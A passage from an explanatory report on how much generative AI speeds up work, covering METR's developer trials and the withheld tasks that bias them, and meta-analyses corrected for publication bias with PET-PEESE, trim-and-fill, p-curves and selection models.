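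The measured times seem sound. Developers reported their own hours, but the team checked them against screen recordings. The recordings showed a 25% slowdown, and the reported hours for the same tasks showed 24%. The recordings also suggest why AI might feel faster. With it, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Some said the work took less effort. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they evidently valued something about it.

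This gap affects who takes part in a trial, because people decide whether to join based on how fast they feel they work. Refusing to work without AI shows that someone expects a large gain from it, but is weaker evidence that they would get one.

### Refusals in the follow-up

METR's follow-up trial combined ten of the original developers with 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects. METR (2026) estimated from more than 800 tasks that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR described the data as an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

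More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to join. Up to half of the participants said they had held back some tasks. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand, because it would be too painful if the coin toss required him to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

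After the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longer ones, the remaining tasks made working without AI look quicker than it was. Some developers also ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound mainly because of these refusals and withheld tasks, though it says they seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

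### Adding the withheld work back in

A simple calculation shows how large the hidden gain could be:

corrected saving = (1 − share withheld) × measured saving + share withheld × saving on the withheld work

Shares of work are measured in the hours the work would take without AI. METR measured a 4% time saving for new recruits. If developers withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time needed for that fifth, the corrected saving is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%. That is more than three times the measured figure, and about three-quarters of it comes from the withheld work, which nobody timed. The next table varies both assumptions.

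| Share of work withheld | AI slows the withheld work by 20% | AI saves 12% of its time | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| 20% | −0.8% | 5.6% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| 40% | −5.6% | 7.2% | 22.4% | 38.4% |

The 90% saving matches the developer who expected to take 2 hours instead of 20. The 20% slowdown is close to what METR measured in early 2025 among people who also expected to be faster. The slowdown is the least likely column, because the tools had improved by late 2025 and METR's interviews suggested larger gains, but a developer's expectation alone isn't enough to rule it out.

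The share of work withheld is also uncertain, because METR knows how many developers withheld tasks but not how much work they withheld. The withheld tasks may have been long, so even a few could make up a large share of the work. If a developer withholds one task in 20, and that task would take 20 hours by hand while the others would take 2 hours each, the withheld task accounts for 20 of 58 hours, or 34% of the work.

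If participants withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time that work took, METR's interval for new recruits (15% less time to 9% more) gives a corrected time saving of about 3% to 22%. The range would be this wide even if both assumptions were exactly right, because it comes from chance error in the measured work.

The submitted tasks give some evidence of how much time AI might have saved on the withheld ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across all the developers. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developers had therefore identified the tasks with larger gains, but AI came far from halving the time on them. If AI also saved 12% on the withheld tasks, the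 corrected saving is only 5.6%.

That may be too low, because people presumably withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. The reanalysis is also rough. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a bigger contrast, and did not estimate how uncertain the results were. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have gained about as much as the best observed ones, the saving rose to about 20%. By the simpler formula above, getting from 4% to 20% would require that 35% of the work was withheld and that AI would have halved the time it took. A saving of around a fifth is possible for developers like these, but it needs strong assumptions, and TFD does not present it as a best guess.

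### METR's figures from surveys and logs

METR has also collected evidence that does not require anyone to give up AI. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. Respondents' median estimates were that their work had become between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

Selection probably inflated the gains reported in METR's survey, because enthusiasts had more reason to answer a long questionnaire about AI. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, which METR suspects is because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least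 two questions. Public work was available for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The respondents' memories may also be unreliable. Looking back, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running at the time, measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the two groups were different and value is not the same as speed. But the developers in that trial also remembered a gain that the recorded times did not show.

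METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has a similar problem with tasks. It used records of work with Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate that seven METR staff did tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. People give an agent the work they think it will do well, so the method leaves out the tasks where the agent would have helped least. METR calls the result a soft upper bound.

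For programmers in late 2025 and early 2026, the trial gives savings of 4% to 18% and the survey gives 67%. The trial is missing some of the keenest users, and the survey is missing most of the people it approached. The true average probably lies between the two estimates, but neither source can narrow that very wide range.

METR is considering other designs, and each has a drawback. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. It could set the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't withhold any, but this would bring back the artificial exercises that its first trial was meant to avoid. Or it could assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same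 effect. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because it must pay people for the extra time they spend working without AI.

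## Pool the studies and correct for missing results

New trials are expensive, so researchers also pool the results of existing ones and estimate how much missing results have inflated the average. Coupé and Wu did both for generative AI. They estimate a gain of about 17% on the tasks where people use it, but this depends on the choice between two corrections, and the other gives 7%.

### How 45 studies qualified

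Coupé and Wu searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for work in English from 2023 onwards that combined a term for generative AI with productivity, performance, quality or quantity. The search returned 687 papers, and they added the first 500 results from Google Scholar. After reading titles and abstracts and skimming the texts, they kept 30. They found another 15 in reference lists and on social media.

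Coupé and Wu included only studies that measured what happened when people used generative AI for work. They left out studies that only asked workers how productive they felt, so their average avoids the kind of self-report that proved wrong among METR's first participants. They also left out studies of students' course results and most comparisons of people with AI working alone. Of the 41 studies they could express as percentages, 33 randomly assigned access to a tool, and the other eight relied on events such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

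A search like this can't find unreported results, and the last 15 studies may lean towards striking findings because reference lists and social media lead to papers people are already discussing. An earlier version by Coupé and Wu covered 34 studies, with 1,008 estimates averaging 22.9%, while the version with 45 studies has 1,161 estimates averaging 26.2%. If the older estimates had stayed the same, the 153 new ones would average about 48%. That figure is rough because Coupé and Wu also seem to have recoded some of the older studies. The newer papers may have higher estimates simply because they tested better tools.

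### Turning results into percentages

The tally of abstracts (31 positive, 12 mixed and two with no significant effect) doesn't account for the size or precision of the results. The mixed studies mostly found gains for some tasks or workers and losses for others. The two with no significant effect were the Copilot trial by Butler and colleagues and a trial of doctors using AI to make diagnoses. The estimates that Coupé and Wu took from the papers themselves average 26.2%, compared with 33% in the abstracts. Half of the estimates from the papers are below 14.7%, and about one in six is zero or negative.

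Those estimates include lines of code, minutes and marks for creativity. To put them on one scale, Coupé and Wu divided each effect, and its standard error, by the average outcome without AI:

percentage gain = effect ÷ average without AI

standard error of the percentage gain = standard error of the effect ÷ average without AI

If the insurer's clerks write 20 letters a day without the assistant and 22 with it, and the standard error is one letter, the gain is 10% with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

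Four of the 45 studies did not report enough information for this calculation. For the others, the result is easiest to interpret when the outcome is a count. When graders mark quality from 0 to 10, a rise from 4 to 5 is a gain of 25%, but if the same scale ran from 10 to 20, the gain would be 7%. Coupé and Wu do not describe converting time savings into gains in output. They acknowledge that their standard errors are slightly too small, because the calculation treats the average without AI as if it were known exactly.

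### Five averages of the same estimates

Coupé and Wu averaged the 1,161 estimates in five ways.

| Method | Average gain | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 7.3 |
| Fixed-effect model | 1.5% | 0.1 |
| Random-effects model | 18.9% | 3.3 |
| Three-level model | 20.4% | 3.5 |
| Three-level model with correlated errors | 16.7% | 2.9 |

The simple average counts every estimate equally, however imprecise. The other methods give precise estimates more weight and rest on different assumptions about why estimates disagree. In the formulas below, μ is the average gain and *e* is the chance error in an estimate, with variance *s*², where *s* is the estimate's standard error.

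*Fixed-effect model:* estimate = μ + *e*

AI has the same effect everywhere, and estimates differ only by chance. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ *s*².

*Random-effects model:* estimate = μ + *u* + *e*

The term *u* is the difference between the true effect in one setting and the average effect, and its variance is τ². Each estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (*s*² + τ²).

*Three-level model:* estimate = μ + *v* + *u* + *e*

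The extra term *v* is a difference shared by all the estimates from one study. The average study supplied 28 estimates, so without *v* a paper with many tables would count as if it were many independent papers.

The fifth method also allows the chance errors within a study to be correlated, because all of a study's results often come from the same people. Coupé and Wu could not estimate this correlation, so they set it at 0.2, which usually fitted the data best.

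The fixed-effect average is so low because the model gives precise studies far more weight than imprecise ones. Suppose one study finds a gain of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, and another finds 30% with a standard error of 10 points. In a fixed-effect model, the precise study gets 10,000 times the weight of the other, and the average is 1.0%. In a random-effects model in which real effects vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the precise study gets only 1.25 times the weight, and the average is 13.9%. Coupé and Wu noted in the earlier version that a handful of very precise studies can have a huge influence on the fixed-effect result. The fixed-effect average also has a tiny standard error, but that figure is correct only if AI has the same effect on every task.

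That is very unlikely here. Reviewers often measure heterogeneity with a statistic called I²:

I² = variance of real effects ÷ (variance of real effects + variance due to chance)

Coupé and Wu found an I² of 99.9%, so almost none of the disagreement between estimates comes from chance. I² is a proportion, so it does not show by how many percentage points AI's effects vary. If every study had recruited ten times as many people, chance error would have shrunk and I² would have risen, although AI's effects would have been the same.

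The standard error of the average can be used to estimate roughly how much the studies' results vary. If the 41 studies count about equally, a standard error of 2.9 points implies a standard deviation of about 19 points (2.9 × √41). If the true average is 16.7%, a new study could easily find anything from a loss of 20% to a gain of 53%. The 16.7% average is therefore much better as a summary of the literature than as a prediction for the insurer's next project.

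### What a funnel plot can show

None of these averages corrects for missing results. Reviewers look for them with a funnel plot, which shows each estimate's size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. The precise estimates cluster at the top, and the imprecise ones spread out below them. If nothing is missing and the studies differ only by chance, the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If researchers have left small, disappointing trials unpublished, the lower left corner has fewer points than the lower right.

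In Coupé and Wu's plot, more estimates fall to the right of the funnel than to the left. Publication bias would produce this asymmetry, but *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, says the two should not be equated. Small studies can find larger effects because they differ from large ones in other ways. The small first trial of Copilot used a short exercise and found a much larger gain than the big trials in three companies. Plotted together, these trials would make a funnel lean to the right, even though all of them are public. Researchers who expect a large effect also need fewer participants to detect it, so they may choose smaller samples in the cases where AI helps most.

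### PET and PEESE

Two regressions use the shape of the funnel to estimate what the average would be if no results were missing. Both predict the result of a perfectly precise study. The reasoning is that such a study would reach significance whenever AI had any effect, so nobody would have a reason to hide it.

The precision-effect test (PET) fits a straight line:

estimate = μ + *b* × standard error + unexplained difference

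The precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) uses the square instead:

estimate = μ + *b* × (standard error)² + unexplained difference

In each case μ, the intercept, is the corrected average, and a positive *b* means that less precise studies report larger gains.

Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, derived both from the arithmetic behind the hundred trials of one assistant. If only significant gains are public, the expected published result is

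true gain + standard error × λ

where λ is the ratio of the bell curve's height to the area beyond the cutoff, which was 1.9 in that example. If the tool has no effect, the cutoff is always 1.96 standard errors above the true gain, so λ is always 2.34 and the published results rise in a straight line with the standard error. PET is then exactly right. If the tool works, precise studies nearly all reach significance and λ is close to zero for them. It grows only as the studies become less precise, so the published results follow a curve that starts flat and then bends upwards, which PEESE matches better.

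Two groups of trials from the earlier example, with standard errors of 2 and 10 points, show the difference. The last two columns come from fitting each equation to the two published averages.

| True gain | Published average, standard error 2 | Published average, standard error 10 | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 23.4% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 24.1% | 1.5% | 5.2% |

PET correctly identifies the useless tool but removes most of the useful tool's gain. PEESE estimates the useful tool's gain about right but also estimates a 3.9% gain for the useless tool.

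Coupé and Wu applied PET and PEESE to their preferred model, the three-level model with correlated errors. PET cut the average from 16.7% to 7.4% (standard error 2.8 points, 95% interval about 2% to 13%), while PEESE left it at 16.7%.

The corrections differ so much because they adjust a typical imprecise estimate by very different amounts. For an estimate with a standard error of 10 points, PET attributes 15 points of the gain to imprecision (1.512 × 0.1, with percentages written as fractions). PEESE attributes only 0.6 points (0.611 × 0.1²), so it corrects very little in this dataset. Its coefficient is also not statistically distinguishable from zero.

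### Why the usual rule leads to 17%

Each method works better in a different case, so Stanley and Doucouliagos suggest using PET's intercept to choose between them. If the intercept differs significantly from zero, there is probably a real effect, and the analyst reports the PEESE figure. If not, the analyst reports the PET figure. Coupé and Wu's PET figure of 7.4% is 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the analyst would report their PEESE figure of 16.7%.

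In simulations by Stanley and Doucouliagos, this rule had the smallest average bias of the methods they compared. But the corrected average can jump when the PET estimate crosses the threshold for significance, which is about 5.5% with a standard error of 2.8 points. If Coupé and Wu's PET estimate had been 5.4% instead of 7.4%, the corrected average would have been 5.4% instead of 16.7%.

The choice of pooling model can trigger the same jump.

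| Method | PET | Significant at 5%? | PEESE | Figure the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.3% | No | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Fixed-effect model | 1.4% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Random-effects model | 7.3% | No | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Three-level model | 8.2% | Yes | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Three-level model with correlated errors | 7.4% | Yes | 16.7% | 16.7% |

With every pooling method except the fixed-effect model, PET gives between 7% and 9% and PEESE gives between 17% and 25%. The rule picks PET for two methods and PEESE for two others. Coupé and Wu have good reason to prefer the three-level models, because most of their studies supply several estimates, but the 17% depends on a significance test that could have gone the other way.

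PET also changed more than PEESE as the literature grew. In the earlier version, with 34 studies, the PET estimate was 10.5% and the PEESE estimate was 16.7%. Adding 11 studies lowered the PET estimate by three points, while the PEESE estimate did not change.

Simulations by Stanley and Doucouliagos suggest that the truth may lie between the PET and PEESE estimates. Each simulation pooled 80 estimates, some or all of them from simulated researchers who repeated their study until it gave a significant gain. With a true effect of 1, an I² of 85% and half of the estimates selected this way, PET averaged 0.93 and PEESE 1.12. With all of them selected, the averages were 0.80 and 1.21. When the true effect was zero, both were too high, but PEESE was much further off. Stanley and Doucouliagos did not simulate an I² close to 99.9%, so these results are only a guide to how the two methods might behave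 on the AI studies.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that PET-PEESE fails to remove publication bias and also "adds substantial bias where none exists". That objection matters most for PET here, since PEESE changed nothing.

### What the measure of fit can settle

Coupé and Wu chose between pooling models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra parameters:

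AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

Coupé and Wu used AIC, where lower is better, to choose among five methods of averaging. The three-level model with correlated errors had the lowest AIC, at 33.4. Coupé and Wu did not use AIC to choose between the two corrections, PET and PEESE. In their preferred model, AIC is −71.2 for PET and 10.1 for PEESE, so it favours PET by 81 points.

AIC values are comparable only if the models fit the same estimates on the same scale and the software calculated the likelihood in a suitable way. PET and PEESE meet the first condition here, but a model of percentage gains and a model of correlations would not. Many programs use restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the variation between studies well but produces likelihoods that depend on the model's explanatory variables, and these differ between PET and PEESE. Viechtbauer (2022), who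 wrote the meta-analysis software metafor, advises in *Questions about model averaging with complex multilevel meta-analytic model* using ordinary maximum likelihood to compare such models.

Coupé and Wu do not state which method they used. PET would probably still fit better after a refit with ordinary maximum likelihood, because the two corrections have the same number of parameters and the gap is large, but confirming this would require running the refit.

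A better fit would not prove that PET's 7.4% is the right average. AIC measures how well a line fits the published estimates, and a line can fit them well for reasons unrelated to missing studies. If imprecise estimates are larger because of how they were calculated, PET will fit closely and subtract a publication bias that does not exist.

### How a shared baseline can imitate missing studies

The conversion to percentages could have done this, because it divides each effect and its standard error by the same number. Suppose the insurer tries its assistant in three offices. In each, clerks write two more letters a day, with a standard error of one letter, but the offices differ in how many letters their clerks wrote before the trial.

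| Letters a day without AI | Extra letters with AI | Percentage gain | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 5 |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 2.5 |

The insurer publishes all three results, but the percentage gain is exactly twice the standard error in every office, so the PET line passes through zero. The PET estimate of the assistant's effect, corrected for publication bias, would be zero, although the assistant worked in every office and the average gain was about 22%.

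This happens only when the percentage gain is larger where the baseline is lower. If the assistant had raised output by 10% in each office, dividing by the baseline would not have tilted the funnel. But Coupé and Wu's studies give some reason to expect the harmful pattern. Less skilled or less experienced workers, who usually start from a lower baseline, gained most in 16 of the 26 papers that reported who gained most. In six papers, who gained most depended on the outcome, and in four, the best performers gained most or everyone gained about equally.

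In *Funnel plots may show asymmetry in the absence of publication bias*, Doleman, Lund and Williams (2020) found similar distortions in nine meta-analyses of painkillers given after surgery, covering 344 trials. They showed that when a treatment's effect depends on how severe patients' symptoms would have been without it, effects and standard errors become correlated, which makes the funnel plot lopsided even if no trial is missing.

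Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues (2017), in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, found a related problem with effects measured in standard deviations. They simulated meta-analyses of 30 small studies with a real effect and no missing results. The usual test for asymmetry gave a false alarm in 67% of them, compared with about 5% when they kept the effects in their original units. With 300 small studies, the rate was 100%.

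The same study also gives reason for caution about the baseline explanation. Zwetsloot and colleagues tested a percentage-type measure, which divides the treated animals' improvement by the gap between untreated and healthy animals, and it gave false alarms at the normal rate. So dividing by a baseline does not always tilt a funnel plot. But their simulated studies all measured the same outcome, while Coupé and Wu's studies measure outcomes ranging from lines of code to the quality of short stories, with very different baselines.

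Both medical teams suggest measuring precision by sample size instead of the standard error. Converting a trial's result into a percentage does not change its number of participants. Running PET on the AI studies with sample size instead would directly test the baseline explanation.

### The same studies on a scale-free measure

Coupé and Wu ran something close to that test. They repeated the analysis with Fisher's Z, a measure of the strength of the link between AI use and the outcome. It starts from the *t* statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom (df), which are roughly the number of observations:

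*r* = *t* ÷ √(*t*² + df)

*Z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

Dividing the effect by its standard error cancels out any baseline. In all three offices *t* is 2, so if the offices have the same number of clerks, they have the same *Z*. The standard error of *Z* depends almost entirely on the number of observations. Using Fisher's Z also let Coupé and Wu include more estimates, 1,934 in all, because studies did not need to report the average outcome without AI.

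The corrections make much less difference on this scale.

| Measure and best-fitting model | Uncorrected | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage gain, three-level model with correlated errors | 16.7% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Fisher's Z, three-level model | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

PET lowers the average percentage gain by 56% but the average Z by only 15%. If missing results had inflated the percentages by the same proportion as Z, the average gain would fall from 16.7% to about 14%. That conversion is crude, since Z measures how reliably AI use goes with better results and not how large the improvement is, but it suggests a much smaller bias than the drop to 7.4% implies.

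The AIC values support this. For the percentages, adding the standard error to the preferred model lowered AIC from 33.4 to −71.2, so the standard error predicted the size of the estimates well. For Fisher's Z, the three-level model scored −3,121.1 without a correction, −3,120.7 with PET and −3,123.3 with PEESE. Adding the standard error barely improved the fit, as we would expect if much of the asymmetry came from the baselines. Asymmetry caused mainly by unpublished studies should have appeared on both scales.

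The question remains open for two reasons. First, the PET coefficient for Fisher's Z is 0.29 with a standard error of 0.61, so its interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.5. The upper end is as large as the coefficient for the percentages, so the data cannot exclude a strong bias. Second, the bias looks severe in models that ignore which study an estimate came from, where PET cuts the simple average of Z from 0.077 to 0.012. Those models deserve less weight, though, because they fit far worse and treat 1,934 estimates from about 45 papers as independent.

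The PET coefficient for the percentages also seems too large for missing results to explain all of it. It is 1.5, compared with 2.34 if AI had no effect and researchers published only significant gains. Even if AI had no effect, about two-thirds of the estimates would have to be selected this way to produce a coefficient of 1.5. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found nothing so severe in registered economics trials, where most of the public results were null. Coupé and Wu took their estimates from full papers, not just abstracts, so their data should include many of the null results that researchers put in later tables. Results from AI trials may still be published more selectively than those from the registered trials, most of which were not about AI.

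### The range the data support

Coupé and Wu conclude that publication bias is not a major factor in this literature. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. The PET test showed a statistically significant link between less precise estimates and larger gains, while the PEESE correction left the estimate effectively unchanged.

A reasonable range for the average gain on a task is 7% to 17%. PET's figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because PET tends to underestimate real effects and because the baselines probably created some of the asymmetry. The Fisher's Z results also point to the upper half of the range. PEESE's 16.7% is a sensible upper figure, since it would be right if almost no results were missing. Allowing for chance error in both estimates widens the range to between 2% and 22%. A labour forecast that multiplies the gain by the share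 of work AI can help with will be more than twice as high with 17% as with 7%.

The average also combines gains in quantity and quality, which an employer would want to separate. After applying the PEESE correction and holding the studies' other characteristics at their averages, Coupé and Wu estimated a gain of 22.5% on measures of quantity (standard error 5.2 points) and 8.0% on measures of quality (standard error 6.8). Chance could explain the difference, but a 17% gain doesn't necessarily mean the insurer would get 17% more letters of the same standard.

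Coupé and Wu did not use other corrections, such as selection models, because the versions available could not handle several estimates per study in a three-level structure.

The tools behind the figure are also old. The paper came out in May 2025, and most of its studies tested tools from 2023 and 2024, mainly ChatGPT and Copilot. Software development has changed most since then. Demirer and colleagues estimated that commits rose 40% with tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types, a cumulative 140% once interactive coding agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents. Commits overstate the gain in finished software, but these figures suggest that the difference between a 2023 tool and a 2026 one could be larger than the ten points that separate PET from PEESE. An average for current tools would need new studies. If reviewers pooled those with the old ones, the result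 would depend mostly on how many of each they had found.

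## Test the corrected figure with other methods

The 7% to 17% range for the average gain comes from PET and PEESE, which both depend on the shape of the funnel. If something other than missing studies tilts the funnel, both can be wrong for the same reason. Other methods offer a partial check because they use different features of the published results, such as how many fall just short of significance.

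### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill assumes that a complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the ones with the most disappointing results. The software ranks the estimates by their distance from the average, starting with 1 for the nearest, and adds up the ranks of those above the average. With *n* estimates and a rank total of *T*,

missing studies = (4*T* − *n*(*n* + 1)) ÷ (2*n* − 1)

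The software removes that many of the highest estimates, recalculates the average and repeats until the count stops changing. It then puts the removed estimates back, adds a mirror image of each one below the average, and averages the whole set.

Trim-and-fill fails badly on the hundred trials of one assistant, where the true gain was 5% and only seven significant results came out. Seven typical results would be 20.0%, 20.8%, 21.8%, 23.0%, 24.5%, 26.6% and 30.7%, which average 23.9%. The three above the average have ranks 1, 4 and 7, so *T* is 12 and the formula gives (48 − 56) ÷ 13, or −0.6, which the software treats as zero. The method therefore estimates that no trials are missing, when 93 are. The significance filter removed everything below 19.6%, and the seven results above it are not lopsided enough to raise the count. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that nobody withheld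 results.

### The p-curve

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced the p-curve in 2014. It uses only significant results, meaning those with a p-value below 0.05, so an analyst doesn't need to know how many non-significant results exist. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero.

If a tool does nothing, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them are below 0.01. If the tool works, more of them are close to zero. For example, about 54% are below 0.01 when each trial has a 50% chance of reaching significance. The analyst looks for the true gain that best reproduces the observed pattern. For the seven results above, this method gives 5%, which is the true gain.

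The method assumes that every trial has the same true gain. The next table repeats the hundred trials with true gains that vary around an average of 5%. The third column shows the single gain that would produce the same published average, which approximates a p-curve estimate.

| Standard deviation of true gains | Published average | Estimate assuming one gain | True average in the published trials | True average in all trials |
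|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 24% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 points | 27% | 18% | 16% | 5% |
| 20 points | 33% | 31% | 27% | 5% |

When gains vary, trials of tasks that suit AI are more likely to reach significance and appear in print. The p-curve then roughly describes the gains in those trials and greatly overstates the average across all trials. The results Coupé and Wu pooled have a standard deviation of about 19 points, close to the bottom row, so a p-curve would be a poor check on their figure.

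### Selection models

A selection model estimates how likely results of different significance are to be published, then gives more weight to the kinds that seldom are. Andrews and Kasy (2019) set out a widely used version in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*. The principle is

weight of a result = 1 ÷ its relative chance of publication

Suppose 40 trials of AI assistants are public. Thirty are significant and average 25%, and ten are not significant and average 6%, so the plain average is 20.3%. Close to the threshold, 15 results fall just above it and three just below. Without selection the two counts should be about equal, so a result that misses significance seems to have a fifth of the chance of publication. Each of the ten insignificant results therefore counts five times:

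(30 × 25% + 50 × 6%) ÷ 80 = 13.1%

The full model uses all the results, not just those near the threshold, to estimate the publication chances and the spread of true gains together. It therefore allows for heterogeneity, unlike the p-curve. But it usually assumes that true gains follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the standard errors, so the shared baselines that can distort PET's estimate could distort this model's too.

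The correction also depends on very few results. The average would be 11.4% with two trials just below the threshold and 14.4% with four. If no insignificant results are public, there is nothing to reweight, and the corrected average depends entirely on the assumed bell curve.

The correction can also be wrong because researchers may nudge results across the threshold. Suppose nine results originally fell on each side, and researchers reanalyzed six of the near misses until they became significant. The counts would again be 15 and three, and the model would weight the average as if 40 more trials existed, even though nobody had hidden any.

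*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) describes a worst-case check. The analyst averages only the results that are not significant in the expected direction, as if significant results were infinitely more likely to be published. In the example, that leaves a 6% gain. If a worthwhile gain remains, a preference for significant results is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

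### Averaging over several models

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) combines several corrections instead of relying on one. The software fits many models with different assumptions about whether there is an effect, whether there is heterogeneity, and what kind of publication bias is present, if any. The bias models include selection models and the PET and PEESE regressions. The final estimate is an average across all the models, weighted by how well each predicted the data. For example, if a PET model gives 7%, a selection model 13% and a model without bias 17%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 10.8%.

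*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* says RoBMA works well when effects vary and tolerates some wrong models. But RoBMA still needs at least one model that is roughly right. If different baselines made the funnel plot asymmetric, the PET models would fit well and lower the average even if there were no publication bias.

In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) simulated different amounts of publication bias, heterogeneity and questionable analysis, and found that no correction method consistently beat the others. They recommend reporting results from several methods and asking which simulated conditions are most plausible for the studies at hand.

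### Coding assistants in the laboratory and at work

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 23 studies of programmers and programming students. Fourteen of them measured productivity, including METR's first trial, Google's trial and the Copilot trials. The team used Hedges' *g*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations:

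*g* = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation between people

After a small adjustment for bias in small samples, the pooled effect on productivity was 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). Converting that to a percentage requires knowing the size of the standard deviation. If the insurer's clerks write 20 letters a day, an effect of 0.33 means 8% more letters when the standard deviation is five letters and 17% more when it is ten.

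I² was 99%, and the true effects varied with a standard deviation of about 0.47. The true effect in a new study could easily fall anywhere from −0.6 to 1.3. Much of the variation came from the setting. The effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure differed significantly from zero.

The company figure is too imprecise to show that the gain disappears at work. Its p-value of 0.448 implies a standard error of about 0.25, so the analysis would detect a true effect of 0.33 only about a quarter of the time. The true effect would have to be 0.7 for the analysis to detect it 80% of the time.

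Maier and colleagues checked for missing studies with Egger's test, which fits the same line as PET but tests whether the slope differs from zero. They found a strong tilt (*z* = 4.52). Trim-and-fill then added no studies, and they suggested that real differences between studies caused the tilt. That is plausible, since the Copilot trials alone would tilt a funnel in this way, but the trim-and-fill result adds little support, as the seven published trials show.

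Another check is to compare studies by their risk of bias. Lower-risk studies averaged 0.08 (interval −0.29 to 0.45), and higher-risk studies averaged 0.50. The difference is not quite significant (*p* = 0.089), and the two groups probably also differ in setting. Still, a manager should put more weight on the company and lower-risk figures than on the pooled 0.33. The studies stop in 2025, so none of these figures applies to the coding agents of late 2026.

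### A meta-analysis that updates itself

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents search for experiments, read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the system had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with generative AI did better than people working alone, with a *g* of 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61).

Egger's test showed that smaller experiments reported larger effects (*p* < 0.001), and trim-and-fill again added no missing results. Egger's test has plenty of power with 451 experiments, so the pattern is real, whatever caused it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that trim-and-fill is not conclusive. They also exclude working papers, theses and technical reports, which are among the most likely places to find disappointing results. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, took eight of their 14 productivity studies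 from preprints.

The agents could also make mistakes. The team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. Those checks are too small to rule out errors across 420 papers.

For 171 effects, researchers had also tested the AI alone. The person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Publication bias is an unlikely explanation for this loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar loss of 0.23 in an earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, and argued that journals would be more inclined to favour gains from working together. Egger's test gave *p* = 0.098 for the 2026 loss of 0.35, but it included only 54 experiments. If the true asymmetry were as large as the measured one, a test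 with this many experiments would detect it less than half the time.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI may exaggerate the loss. Suppose the person and the AI are equally good, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. The higher of the two measurements will exceed their true value by 0.11 on average, so a combination that is exactly as good as either will seem 0.11 worse. Corrections for publication bias would not remove this error, because it doesn't come from missing studies.

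### The 371 labour-market estimates

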